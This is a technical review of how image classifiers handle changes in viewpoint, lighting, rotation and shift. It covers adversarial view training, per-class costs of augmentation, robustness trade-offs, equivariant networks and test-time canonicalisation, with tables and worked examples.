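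The time needed to search for harmful views depends heavily on the image generator. Ruan and colleagues report that ViewFool took 8 hours per object on one V100 graphics card, while VIAT took 3 minutes. At those rates, 900 objects would take 300 days with ViewFool and 45 hours with VIAT. Both searches use about 5,000 pictures per object at their usual settings, so the difference must come mostly from VIAT's faster rendering with Instant-NGP, a much quicker form of NeRF. If the timed runs used those settings, rendering and classifying each picture took about 5.8 seconds with ViewFool and 36 milliseconds with VIAT.

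At that speed, VIAT's later updates would take about an hour per pass through the data, or roughly two and a half days for the remaining 59 passes. Updating all 900 objects in every pass would take about 22 days. These estimates exclude the time needed to reconstruct the objects and train the classifier.

VIAT also saves computation by reusing its distribution of harmful views. It can draw as many new views as needed and render only those, without another search. Training batches contain only one rendered picture for every 32 ordinary photographs, which further limits the rendering.

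A diffusion model, such as the IC-Light relighting model that Liu, Ruan and colleagues used to attack VLMs, could also serve as G. It would need far more compute inside a training loop, because it makes each picture in many steps. If it takes 25 steps at 5 units each, C_gen is 125 and a training step with k = 10 takes 1,261 units. Generating the pictures once and storing them would avoid most of this computation, but the stored pictures couldn't be adapted as the network's weaknesses change. That may be acceptable for lighting, since the search added little in Wong and Kolter's test on real photographs.

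### Gains on real photographs

The main objection to all of these methods is that the network learns to handle images produced by G, which may differ from real photographs. Ruan and colleagues tested this by evaluating their ResNet-50 on several other datasets, restricted to the categories it had trained on. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Random views | VIAT |
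|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V, harmful renderings | 28.2 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| MIRO, objects seen from all around | 57.4 | 58.8 | 65.9 |
| OOWL, objects seen from several sides | 51.4 | 51.2 | 52.1 |
| CO3D, videos filmed around objects | 64.7 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| ObjectNet | 35.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 19.0 | 18.7 | 20.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 45.1 | 45.1 | 46.5 |

VIAT gains 51 points on harmful renderings of held-out objects, but only 1.5 points on ObjectNet and 1.4 on CO3D. Even these small gains may have little to do with viewpoint. VIAT gains about as much on ImageNet-A (1.3 points), which consists of photographs that earlier networks got wrong for many different reasons, and on ImageNet-R (1.5 points), which consists of paintings, cartoons and other depictions. If the gain on ObjectNet came from better handling of odd angles, it should be larger than the gain on ImageNet-R. The gain is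 much larger on MIRO, at 8.5 points, and MIRO covers a wider range of views than CO3D.

On Objectron, a set of videos of everyday objects, VIAT's gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. Chairs gained 0.9 points and remained very hard, at 39.75%.

Some shrinkage is expected, since these photographs weren't selected to fool the network. An ordinary ResNet-50 already recognised 76% of the Objectron shoes, so training on extreme views had fewer errors to correct. A fairer test would be to search for views that cause errors, photograph real objects from those positions and compare the two networks on the photographs. Ruan and colleagues show individual frames that the VIAT network classified correctly and the ordinary one didn't, but we can't tell from these examples how often this happens.

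Robey and colleagues got much better results with real photographs. In their SVHN and GTSRB tests, accuracy on brighter photographs rose by 40 points for house numbers and by up to 24 for traffic signs. They had trained G on unlabelled photographs showing the same conditions as the test. The task was also easier, because brightening a whole picture, unlike moving a lamp, requires no knowledge of shape.

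How closely G's training pictures resemble the final photographs seems to matter more than the strength of the search. VIAT's renderer had accurate shapes, but its objects were synthetic, with only nine per category, so the network may have learned how those particular objects look from behind. More varied objects might help, and so might real ones reconstructed from phone videos, now that the search takes minutes. Wong and Kolter's generator learned from photographs of real scenes, yet training on its images still gave worse results on real photographs than training on the photographs themselves, so realistic training data doesn't fully solve the problem.

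## What training for invariance costs in accuracy

Training on altered pictures takes extra computing time, and learned generators also need extra data. Training for invariance can also cause losses that don't show up in average accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Accuracy may fall on some classes while the average improves, and the network may become less robust to pixel noise or to other semantic perturbations.

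### Classes that lose while the average gains

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that strong augmentation can lower accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by as much as 20%, even when it raises average accuracy. They studied random resized cropping, a standard step that cuts a random piece out of each training picture and enlarges it to full size. At the usual setting, the piece can be as small as 8% of the picture's area.

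Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, used the same set-up with a ResNet-50 to find the cause. Reducing the smallest crop from 60% of the picture to 8% raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8%, but lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 53.9% on the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most.

Training on random crops can lower accuracy on some classes, and one possible explanation is that classes overlap. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its training label is still "car". The network therefore learns to label pictures of wheels as "car", so cropping the car images lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class.

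Faulty labels account for much of the measured harm. Many ImageNet pictures deserve more than one label, sometimes because two classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", mean nearly the same thing. When Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with labels that allow several correct answers per picture, the average drop on the 50 classes shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. For "barn spider", accuracy under the original labels fell from 63% to 47% as cropping got stronger, but under the new labels the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy.

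Chance probably explains some of the rest. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a drop of 4 points is a difference of two pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues also measure each drop from the best score at any crop setting, which tends to select scores that were high by luck and so makes the drops look larger.

Some of the harm is real, though. In the most affected classes, about 53% of the confusions examined were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% were between classes with nearly the same meaning. The remaining 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow. These are the most worrying because relabelling would not make the predictions correct.

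The explanation also suggests a remedy. Balestriero and colleagues had tried switching off the augmentation for the harmed classes, which in Kirichenko and colleagues' test made matters worse, lowering accuracy on the 50 classes to 43.0%. If the car pictures cause the trouble, weaker cropping of wheels can't help. Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes that the network had started to predict wrongly more often, like "car" in the example. For each one, they chose the crop setting that minimised

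false positives + false negatives

where false positives are pictures of other things that the network assigns to the class, and false negatives are pictures of the class that it misses. Changing the setting for 50 such classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 53.9% to 56.3% and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points. That recovers a little under half of the loss. The figure may be slightly too high, because they chose the settings using the same validation pictures. A small vision transformer improved by a similar amount, from 52.3% to 55.5%, after a change to only ten classes.

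*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines the same effect in methods that blend two training pictures into one. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method to reduce the effect. It measures success by how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes. That measure can mislead, because the range also widens when the easiest class improves and no class gets worse.

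Most of this evidence comes from cropping. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar confusions with colour changes and with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations, but they didn't study viewpoint. If their explanation extends to viewpoint, training on mugs from every side, including views that hide the handle, should lower accuracy on tumblers. The remedy would be to leave out some views of the mug.

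### Pixel-trained networks on rotated pictures

Training networks to resist ℓ∞ perturbations doesn't reliably make them better at handling rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained this way on the same grid of 775 settings as their other networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained |
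|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 99.3 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 80.2 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 88.0 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8 | 34.1 | 66.2 | 59.0 |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0 | 72.0 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Full grid | 26.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network much worse at handling shifts but hardly changed its results on rotations. It is unclear why shifts in particular suffered. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly on the full grid but fell on shifts alone and on rotations alone. Rowe and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell for combined rotations and shifts, so the small gain on the full grid may not be general.

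Engstrom and colleagues also combined the two attacks by adding harmful pixel noise to rotated and shifted pictures, and found that the drops in accuracy roughly added up. In a hypothetical example, a network starts at 100% accuracy, noise alone lowers accuracy by 20 points, and rotation alone lowers it by 30. Both together would leave about 50%, slightly less than the 56% (0.8 × 0.7) expected if the failures were independent.

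### A proof that the two can conflict

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, argue that the conflict is sometimes unavoidable. They prove it for an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the "picture" is a list of d + 1 numbers:

x₀ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x_t = 2 c_t y / √d + noise, for t = 1, …, d

Here c is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The number x₀ is a strong clue to the label, while every other number, x_t, is a very weak one. With d = 10,000, the label moves each x_t by only 0.02, far less than the noise. But adding up the weak clues with the right signs gives the correct label about 97.7% of the time.

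The semantic perturbation shifts the weak clues around in a circle, as a quarter turn moves a picture's pixels around its centre, and leaves x₀ in place. In this construction, a classifier tuned to the original pattern scores at most 85% after such a shift, so robustness to shifts isn't automatic. According to the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, the attacker may change every number by up to 4/√d, which is 0.04 in this example. That is just enough to reverse all the weak clues, turning an offset of +0.02 into −0.02.

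If S is the accuracy after random shifts and A is the accuracy under the pixel attack, the theorem is equivalent to

A ≤ 1 − S (1 − p) / p

With p = 0.6 and S = 97%, A can't exceed about 35%. With p = 0.95 and the same S, the limit rises to about 95%, so S and A hardly conflict.

The severity therefore depends on how good the strong clue is. A classifier that uses x₀ alone scores p on both measures, since the shift doesn't move x₀ and a change of 0.04 can't turn +1 into −1. It is also perfectly invariant to the shifts, so invariance itself doesn't conflict with pixel robustness here. The conflict comes from using weak clues to gain accuracy, because the attacker can reverse them. Kamath and colleagues accept a similar reading, in which pixel robustness trades off against accuracy on data that includes transformed pictures.

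The theorem also assumes that the attacker can make changes large enough to reverse every weak clue, and that the transformation only rearranges the input values, without cropping or blurring. Nobody knows how closely photographs fit these assumptions.

### Experiments in both directions

Kamath and colleagues then trained real networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The networks became less robust to pixel attacks as the range of random rotations in training widened. Training against larger pixel attacks made the networks change their labels more often under random rotations and shifts.

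The table shows the percentage accuracy of a VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The pixel attack has a budget of 8/255, and the rotations are random, up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Natural | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.05 | 34.0 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Pixel attacks on rotated pictures | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
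| Pixel attacks, then rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Rotations, then pixel attacks | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Rotations, then gradual training on both | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Pixel training alone lowered accuracy on rotated pictures by less than one point, even though natural accuracy fell by almost 13 points. Rotation training also barely reduced robustness at this budget, because the ordinary network had almost none to begin with. The drop in robustness that Kamath and colleagues report for rotation training appears at smaller budgets, such as 2/255.

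The conflict is much clearer when one network has to learn both skills. Training on attacked, rotated pictures from the start reduced natural accuracy to 54.6%. Learning one after the other failed because the network forgot the first while learning the second. The gradual method in the last row raises both the range of rotations and the pixel budget in stages. It beats training on both at full strength by 4 to 12 points on every measure, but its natural accuracy is still 26 points below that of the ordinary network.

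### Training for both at once

Much of this loss in accuracy may come from requiring invariance to full 180-degree rotations, since the loss is much smaller when the rotations and shifts are small. Rowe and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on pixel attacks, on small rotations and shifts, and on combinations of the two, using a consistency penalty in every method. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the harmful rotation or shift found by grid search.

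| Training | Natural | Pixel attack | Rotation and shift | Both applied together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and shifts | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel attacks | 84.9 | 56.6 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| Worse of the two | 84.7 | 54.8 | 77.4 | 20.4 |
| Random mix | 83.7 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 40.2 |

Adding rotations and shifts to training against pixel perturbations lowered accuracy on unmodified images by at most 1.3 points and robustness to pixel perturbations by at most 2.6 points. It raised accuracy on harmful rotations and shifts by more than 57 points. Nearly all the loss of accuracy on unmodified images came from the pixel training itself. This is good evidence against a severe trade-off for small rotations, at least on CIFAR-10.

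The "worse of the two" method comes from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019). For each picture, the method finds a harmful pixel change and a harmful rotation, then trains on whichever gives the higher loss. This prepares the network for an attacker who picks one kind of change, but not for one who rotates the picture and then adds noise. Rowe and colleagues credit Tramèr and Boneh with first identifying this combined setting and with proving, in a simple statistical model, that it is harder to defend against. Tramèr and Boneh's analysis made the attacker split a fixed strength between the two changes, while Rowe and colleagues allow each at full strength.

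Rowe and colleagues prove a harsher result for a similar artificial task in which the transformation can also move the strong clue to another position. A linear classifier, which adds up the numbers with fixed weights, can score above 99% on this task's unaltered data, but none can do better than guessing against both changes together. The proof doesn't cover deep networks. In practice, the random mix, which trains on a pixel attack, a rotation or both for each picture, reached 40.2%, or 35.3% under a stronger pixel attack.

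Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found that the conflict depends on the type of spatial change. Stronger pixel training made networks less robust to rotations and shifts but more robust to local warping, which moves neighbouring pixels by slightly different amounts. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to which parts of the picture affect the output most. In pixel-trained and warp-trained networks, those parts tend to lie around an object's outline, while in rotation-trained networks they are spread over the whole picture.

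They then trained on four losses at once (natural, pixel, warping and rotation) with adjustable weights. At each step, their method chooses weights α_i that minimise

Σ (α_i L_i − α_j L_j)², summed over all pairs of losses

The weights must add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the three robust losses must equal a chosen value r. Keeping the weighted losses close together stops any one of them from dominating, and a higher r puts more emphasis on robustness. The aim is a Pareto-optimal network, in which no loss can fall without another rising.

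On CIFAR-10, the method's three robustness scores were only 0.5 to 2 points higher than those from giving all the losses equal weight. With a stronger pixel attack in training, its natural accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 56.4% for equal weights, and its rotation score was 16 points higher. But its pixel and warping scores were each about 5 points lower, so the gains came partly from a different balance between the scores. Fixed but unequal weights might have done as well.

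Sun and colleagues' rotation scores also come from a gradient search, a method Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 57.3% under this search, far above the 2.8% in Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, although the higher figure is an average over several attack strengths. Sun and colleagues argue that searching over warping as well as rotation makes the loss surface smoother, but training against this combined search lowered the rotation score to 41.0%.

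### Twenty-four transformations in one network

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021), in *Beyond Lp Norms*, asked whether one network can resist 24 different transformations. These fall into five groups: geometric changes, noise, blur, brightness and contrast, and simulated weather. Despite its name, their "ensemble training" produces a single network. At each step, it applies one randomly chosen transformation to each picture at a random setting.

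Ensemble training raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet from 21.4% to 50.0% when each transformation was applied at the worst of 50 random settings. Accuracy on untransformed images also rose, from 68.4% to 71.8%.

The rise in natural accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline network trained without any augmentation. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, trained on random crops, reached 76.0%. The training set-ups differ, but ensemble training may lower accuracy by a few points compared with normal practice.

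Sehwag and colleagues also trained a separate network for each transformation. The table gives the average gain in robust accuracy over the baseline, in percentage points.

| Group | Separate networks | One network for all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 27.8 | 21.0 |
| Noise | 37.3 | 38.1 |
| Blur | 26.7 | 28.2 |
| Brightness and contrast | 26.8 | 22.1 |
| Weather | 37.7 | 32.9 |

The single network lost 5 to 7 points in three groups and gained slightly in the other two. These losses seem modest given that training on one group gave almost no protection against the others, lowering robust accuracy on them by 0.25 points on average.

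However, an average over 24 separate tests is a lenient measure, because every picture could still be misclassified under at least one transformation. Sehwag and colleagues also tested one transformation at a time, so their results don't cover a rotated picture taken in fog, the kind of combination that most reduced the accuracy of Rowe and colleagues' networks.

Training on ℓ∞ perturbations as well as the other changes lowered robustness to those other changes by only 1% to 5% and raised accuracy under pixel attack from 0% to 64%. Rowe and colleagues also found a small conflict, but this result comes from a ten-class version of ImageNet. Sehwag and colleagues report the 0% result at a perturbation budget of 2/255, half the usual one for ImageNet.

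### Large pretrained models

These experiments mostly used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets, and the newest detailed results, from Kirichenko and colleagues, extend only to a small vision transformer. The experiments don't establish whether any of the three losses in accuracy occurs in models such as CLIP or DINOv3, which were trained on far larger datasets.

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses the question only indirectly. Saxena and colleagues didn't compare training methods, so their results for VLMs don't show whether gaining robustness to one change reduces robustness to another. Volkov and colleagues' new ImageNet labels would allow a stricter test of harm to individual classes than the labels Kirichenko and colleagues used. This test would take fairly little compute, because it needs only each class's accuracy before and after extra training such as *Omniview-Tuning*.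 Testing for a conflict with pixel robustness would take much more compute, because it requires adversarial training of a large model.

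## Invariant architectures and corrections at test time

Training on altered pictures makes a network more likely to give the same label to a picture and its tilted copy, but the network's structure does not guarantee it. One alternative is to design the network so that its outputs must respond to a transformation in a known way. Another is to keep an existing network and either take a vote over its labels for several altered copies of each new picture, or convert the picture to a standard version before classifying it.

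### Blurring before subsampling

Convolutional networks become sensitive to one-pixel shifts when they keep only every second value of a layer. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added a blur before this step, as signal engineers would. His example is max-pooling, a common operation that takes the largest value in each small window, usually moving the window two places at a time. Applied to the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 with windows of two, it gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one place, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1.

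Zhang splits max-pooling into two operations. Taking the maximum at every position gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and shifting the input merely moves this row along. The trouble starts when the network discards every second value. Zhang therefore first replaces each value with a weighted average of itself (weight 1/2) and its two neighbours (1/4 each). Treating the row as a loop, this gives

0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75

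Keeping every second value now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The results still differ, but by at most 0.25 instead of 1.

With a slightly wider blur, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.16% to 77.04%, even though blurring discards information. Its consistency, the share of cases in which two random shifts of a picture get the same label, rose from 89.20% to 91.31%, so about a fifth of the disagreements disappeared. Doubling the number of layers raised consistency by only 0.6 points.

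The effect was larger on CIFAR-10. A VGG network trained without shifted copies had a consistency of 88.1%, and the widest blur raised this to 98.1%. Training on shifted copies without the blur gave 96.6%, and using both gave 98.8% but lowered accuracy on shifted pictures from 93.8% to 93.2%. The widest blur made each forward pass about 12% slower. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of a narrower blur, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, probably because ordinary training rewards correct labels rather than consistent ones.

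Consistency is an average over random shifts, so it can hide failures on unusual pictures. Azulay and Weiss tested networks with this kind of blur and found that they were invariant for pictures similar to the training images. For unusual pictures, a one-pixel shift still had a chance as high as 20% of changing the label. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps between the filters. These steps typically set every negative value to zero, which puts sharp corners into a smooth signal, creating fine detail that the next subsampling step can't represent.

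Two later designs aim for exact invariance. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) replaces the usual nonlinear steps with polynomials. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, so the new detail has a known limit and a sufficiently fine grid can represent it. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) instead chooses which values to keep based on the signal's content. For the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the network could keep the values in either the odd or the even positions, whichever have the larger total. It then keeps 1, 1, 1 both before and after a one-place shift.

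Chaman and Dokmanić separated the effect of subsampling from that of the image's edges by using circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side return on the other. But when a camera moves, part of the scene leaves the frame and new content enters, and no subsampling rule can make up for that.

### Equivariance and the four quarter turns

A network that discards position and angle too early can't tell whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement. For example, two eyes, a nose and a mouth make a face only if they are in the right places. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, therefore build layers that keep this information in an orderly form. A layer Φ is equivariant to a set of transformations if, for every transformation g in the set,

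Φ(T_g x) = T′_g Φ(x)

A layer is equivariant if transforming the picture with T_g and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer first and then transforming its output with a matching T′_g. Invariance is the special case in which T′_g changes nothing. An ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts (apart from edge effects) but not to rotations, because its filters always have the same orientation.

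Cohen and Welling's solution is to apply each filter in every orientation. For the group of quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts, the first layer computes

(x ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ x(y) ψ(g⁻¹y), summed over all pixels y

where ψ is the filter and g is a combination of a turn and a shift. A 2×2 example shows what the formula does. Suppose that the filter's values, read clockwise from the top left corner, are 1, 2, 0, 0, and that a patch of the picture contains 3, 1, 0, 0 in the same order. A clockwise quarter turn moves every value one place along its list, so the turned patch is 0, 3, 1, 0. To get each response, the layer multiplies the filter and the patch value by value and adds up the results.

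| Filter turned by | Filter values | Response to patch | Response to turned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 270° | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 6 | 0 |

An ordinary convolution would compute only the top row, and its response would change from 5 to 6 when the patch is turned. The group convolution keeps all four responses. Turning the patch moves each response down one row, and the last moves to the top. Later layers need filters with one slice for each orientation. To turn such a filter, the program rotates every slice and moves the slices along by one place, which keeps the layer equivariant.

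The network becomes invariant only if it combines the four responses at the end in a way that ignores their order, such as taking their maximum or sum. Here the maximum is 6 and the sum is 12, whichever way the patch is turned. The network in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) has a final pooling layer of this kind, which suits images of tissue because they have no natural upright position.

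Cohen and Welling's group-equivariant network had an error of 2.28% on a rotated version of MNIST, the best result at the time. Its equivariance to rotation is exact only for quarter turns, which move every pixel of a square grid onto a pixel position. Yang and colleagues found with G-ResNet that such networks still need rotated training images to handle smaller turns.

### What the built-in symmetry gains

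Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built equivariance to quarter turns into ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and compared four versions on nine datasets. Two versions have the same equivariant layers, but one passes the four orientations to the classifier separately, while the other first combines them into an invariant summary. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary pictures after training from scratch and, from a separate test, the share of predicted labels that stayed the same under quarter turns.

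| Network | Accuracy | Labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% | 66% |
| Ordinary, trained on quarter turns | 49.5% | 90% |
| Equivariant, orientations kept separate | 67.5% | 69% |
| Equivariant, invariant summary | 62.5% | 100% by design |

The most accurate network was hardly more stable under rotation than the ordinary one. Its layers respond predictably when an image is rotated, but the classifier on top can still give a different label for each orientation. Its ten-point advantage is therefore in natural accuracy rather than robustness. The invariant summary loses five of those points but is completely stable, and it still scores 13 points higher than an ordinary network trained on quarter turns.

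The gain in accuracy depends mainly on the number of training images, N. Hölzl and colleagues fitted the line

gain in percentage points ≈ 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N

This predicts a gain of about 14 points with 10,000 images and no gain with about 267,000. The break-even point is only a rough estimate, because it comes from nine datasets and lies just beyond the largest of them. After pre-training on ImageNet, the equivariant network scored 2.84 points lower than the ordinary one, which suggests that a large training set can replace built-in equivariance.

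Building symmetry into ConvNeXt helped most on photographs of aircraft, with a gain of almost 28 points, even though aircraft photographs are nearly always upright. The gain was under two points on tissue slides, where orientation has no meaning. The tissue dataset was by far the largest, which fits the idea that built-in symmetry mostly makes up for scarce data. A similar comparison of two vision transformers found an average gain of 10.5 points but only 2.6 on aircraft, so the aircraft result may be specific to ConvNeXt.

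### Why viewpoint doesn't fit the same design

Group convolutions work because quarter turns form a group. Camera movements in space also form a group, but no filter can compute or undo their effect on a picture, because that effect depends on surfaces the picture doesn't show.

Some changes of lighting also lose information. A program can undo a mild change of contrast almost exactly, but if the change turns several shades of light grey into pure white, nothing in the new picture shows which shade each pixel had.

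A classifier can get around the problem by storing the shape of the object in advance. A neural mesh model has a rough 3D mesh for each category, with a list of numbers at every vertex that describes how the surface usually looks there. A convolutional network computes similar lists for each place in the photograph. For each category, the program then searches for the pose v in which the two match best:

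score = max over v of the average of F(p_i(v)) · m_i

Here m_i is the list stored at vertex i, p_i(v) is where that vertex would appear in the picture, and F is the network's list for that place. The average covers only the vertices that would be visible. The category with the highest score becomes the label.

If a car turns around, the best-fitting pose changes but the best-fitting category should not, because the mesh already includes the back of the car. Training requires a shape for each category and photographs labelled with the object's pose as well as its name. The program must also search through poses for every category, which is feasible for a dozen kinds of vehicle but much harder for ImageNet's thousand labels. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points to the same limit in a related method by Chen and colleagues,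 which estimates pose by comparing generated views with the picture and works only for particular categories.

### Voting over altered copies

The simplest correction at test time uses the existing network. Engstrom and colleagues make several copies of each picture, shift each one at random by up to 5% of its size and rotate it by up to 15 degrees, classify them all and return the most common label. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without the vote. The grid is the same 775 rotations and shifts as before.

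| Network | Natural | Natural, vote | Grid | Grid, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 73.2 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0 | 72.4 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 80.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0 | 92.7 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 69.2 | 77.3 |

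Voting works well when the network gets most of the nearby settings right. Suppose each of 11 copies has a 20% chance of getting the same wrong label, independently of the others. That label then wins the vote only about 1% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it wins about 75% of the time, so voting makes the error more likely than using a single copy would.

Voting lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's natural accuracy by 12 points because it replaced upright pictures, which the network classified well, with tilted ones, which it often got wrong. On MNIST, voting even lowered an ordinary network's grid accuracy, from 26.0% to 18.8%. But after worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10, voting improved both natural and grid accuracy.

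An attacker can still gain by choosing the angle. If the attacker turns a picture by 30 degrees, some of the copies used in the vote will be rotated by up to 45 degrees, beyond the range used in training. Engstrom and colleagues widened the training range to 40 degrees, which covers most of these cases and raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy with voting to 81.5%. The vote is also random, so the same picture can get different labels on different runs. Randomised smoothing adds a statistical guarantee to this kind of vote.

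### Canonicalisation by minimising an energy

Instead of classifying many versions of a picture, a program can choose one standard version and classify only that. Singhal and colleagues build on a formulation by Kaba and colleagues (2022), which selects the transformation that gives the lowest value of some function E, called the energy:

h(x) = argmin over t in G of E(t(x))

Here G is the set of allowed transformations, and h(x) is the transformation in G that minimises the energy. The classifier then receives the transformed image, h(x)(x), instead of x.

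The result is invariant if G is a group. Suppose that somebody transforms the picture by s, and let t* be the best transformation for the original x. Applying t*s⁻¹ to the new picture undoes s and then applies t*:

(t*s⁻¹)(s(x)) = t*(x)

The pictures x and s(x) have the same set of versions, because s only changes the order in which the program checks them. If the program checks every version and only one has the lowest energy, it selects that version for both pictures, so the classifier receives the same input and returns the same label.

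The proof holds for almost any energy. For example, E could be minus the brightness of the top left corner. All four quarter turns of the earlier 2×2 patch would then become 3, 1, 0, 0, with the brightest value in that corner. The same rule would make the classifier perfectly invariant to quarter turns of photographs, but it would turn many of them on their side. To get correct labels, the energy also has to be lowest for versions that the classifier handles well. Mondal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training the canonicaliser on the target dataset, so that it chooses orientations typical of the training pictures.

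Limiting the range of angles breaks the guarantee of invariance because the allowed rotations no longer form a group. If the program can turn a picture by up to 30 degrees either way, it can produce versions of an upright photograph from −30 to 30 degrees, but if the same photograph starts out tilted by 20 degrees, the range is −10 to 50. If the energy is lowest at −25 degrees, the program finds that version only for the upright photograph. A change of viewpoint has no inverse, so canonicalisation can only be approximate for viewpoints.

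### FoCAL step by step

Singhal and colleagues' method, FoCAL, takes its energy from large models that other people have already trained. It has four steps.

1. Make candidates. For in-plane rotation, the program turns the picture in steps of 45 degrees, which gives eight versions. For viewpoint, it uses TRELLIS, a generative model that builds a 3D object from one picture, and renders that object from 60 directions.
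2. Compute an energy for each candidate from CLIP, from a diffusion model or from both.
3. If there are too many possible candidates to try them all, use the energies so far to decide which to try next.
4. Give the candidate with the lowest energy to the classifier.

The CLIP part compares the candidate with the written name of every label:

E_CLIP = α × (mean similarity) − β × (highest similarity)

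Singhal and colleagues mostly use α = 1 and β = 0.5. In an invented example, a chair seen from the front might have a mean similarity of 0.10 and a highest similarity of 0.30, which gives an energy of −0.05. From below, the values might be 0.12 and 0.24, which give an energy of 0. The program would choose the front view, which has the lower energy because one label stands out more clearly.

The diffusion part measures how typical a picture looks. The program adds random noise ε to the picture, and the diffusion model (Stable Diffusion) produces an estimate ε̂ of that noise:

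E_diff = average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²

The diffusion model learned to remove noise from ordinary photographs, so its estimates tend to be better for pictures that resemble them. The total energy is a weighted sum of one part from CLIP and one from the diffusion model. In a test, CLIP alone found the correct angle 68.9% of the time, the diffusion model alone 82.7%, and the two together 89.5%.

For changes with continuous parameters, such as a shift in colour, FoCAL uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a smooth surface to the energies it has computed and estimates how uncertain the surface is at each point. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement, updates the surface and repeats. This usually finds a good setting within 50 to 100 evaluations, while a fine grid over several parameters could require thousands.

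FoCAL leaves all the networks unchanged, and Singhal and colleagues describe it as training-free. But they tuned the weights in its energy function on small training or validation sets to maximise accuracy, so the method still needs some labelled images.

### Results for rotation, colour and contrast

The table gives ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for upright pictures and for pictures rotated to a random one of the eight angles. FoCAL used only the CLIP energy in these tests, to save computation.

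| Classifier | Upright | Upright, FoCAL | Turned | Turned, FoCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 73.9 |

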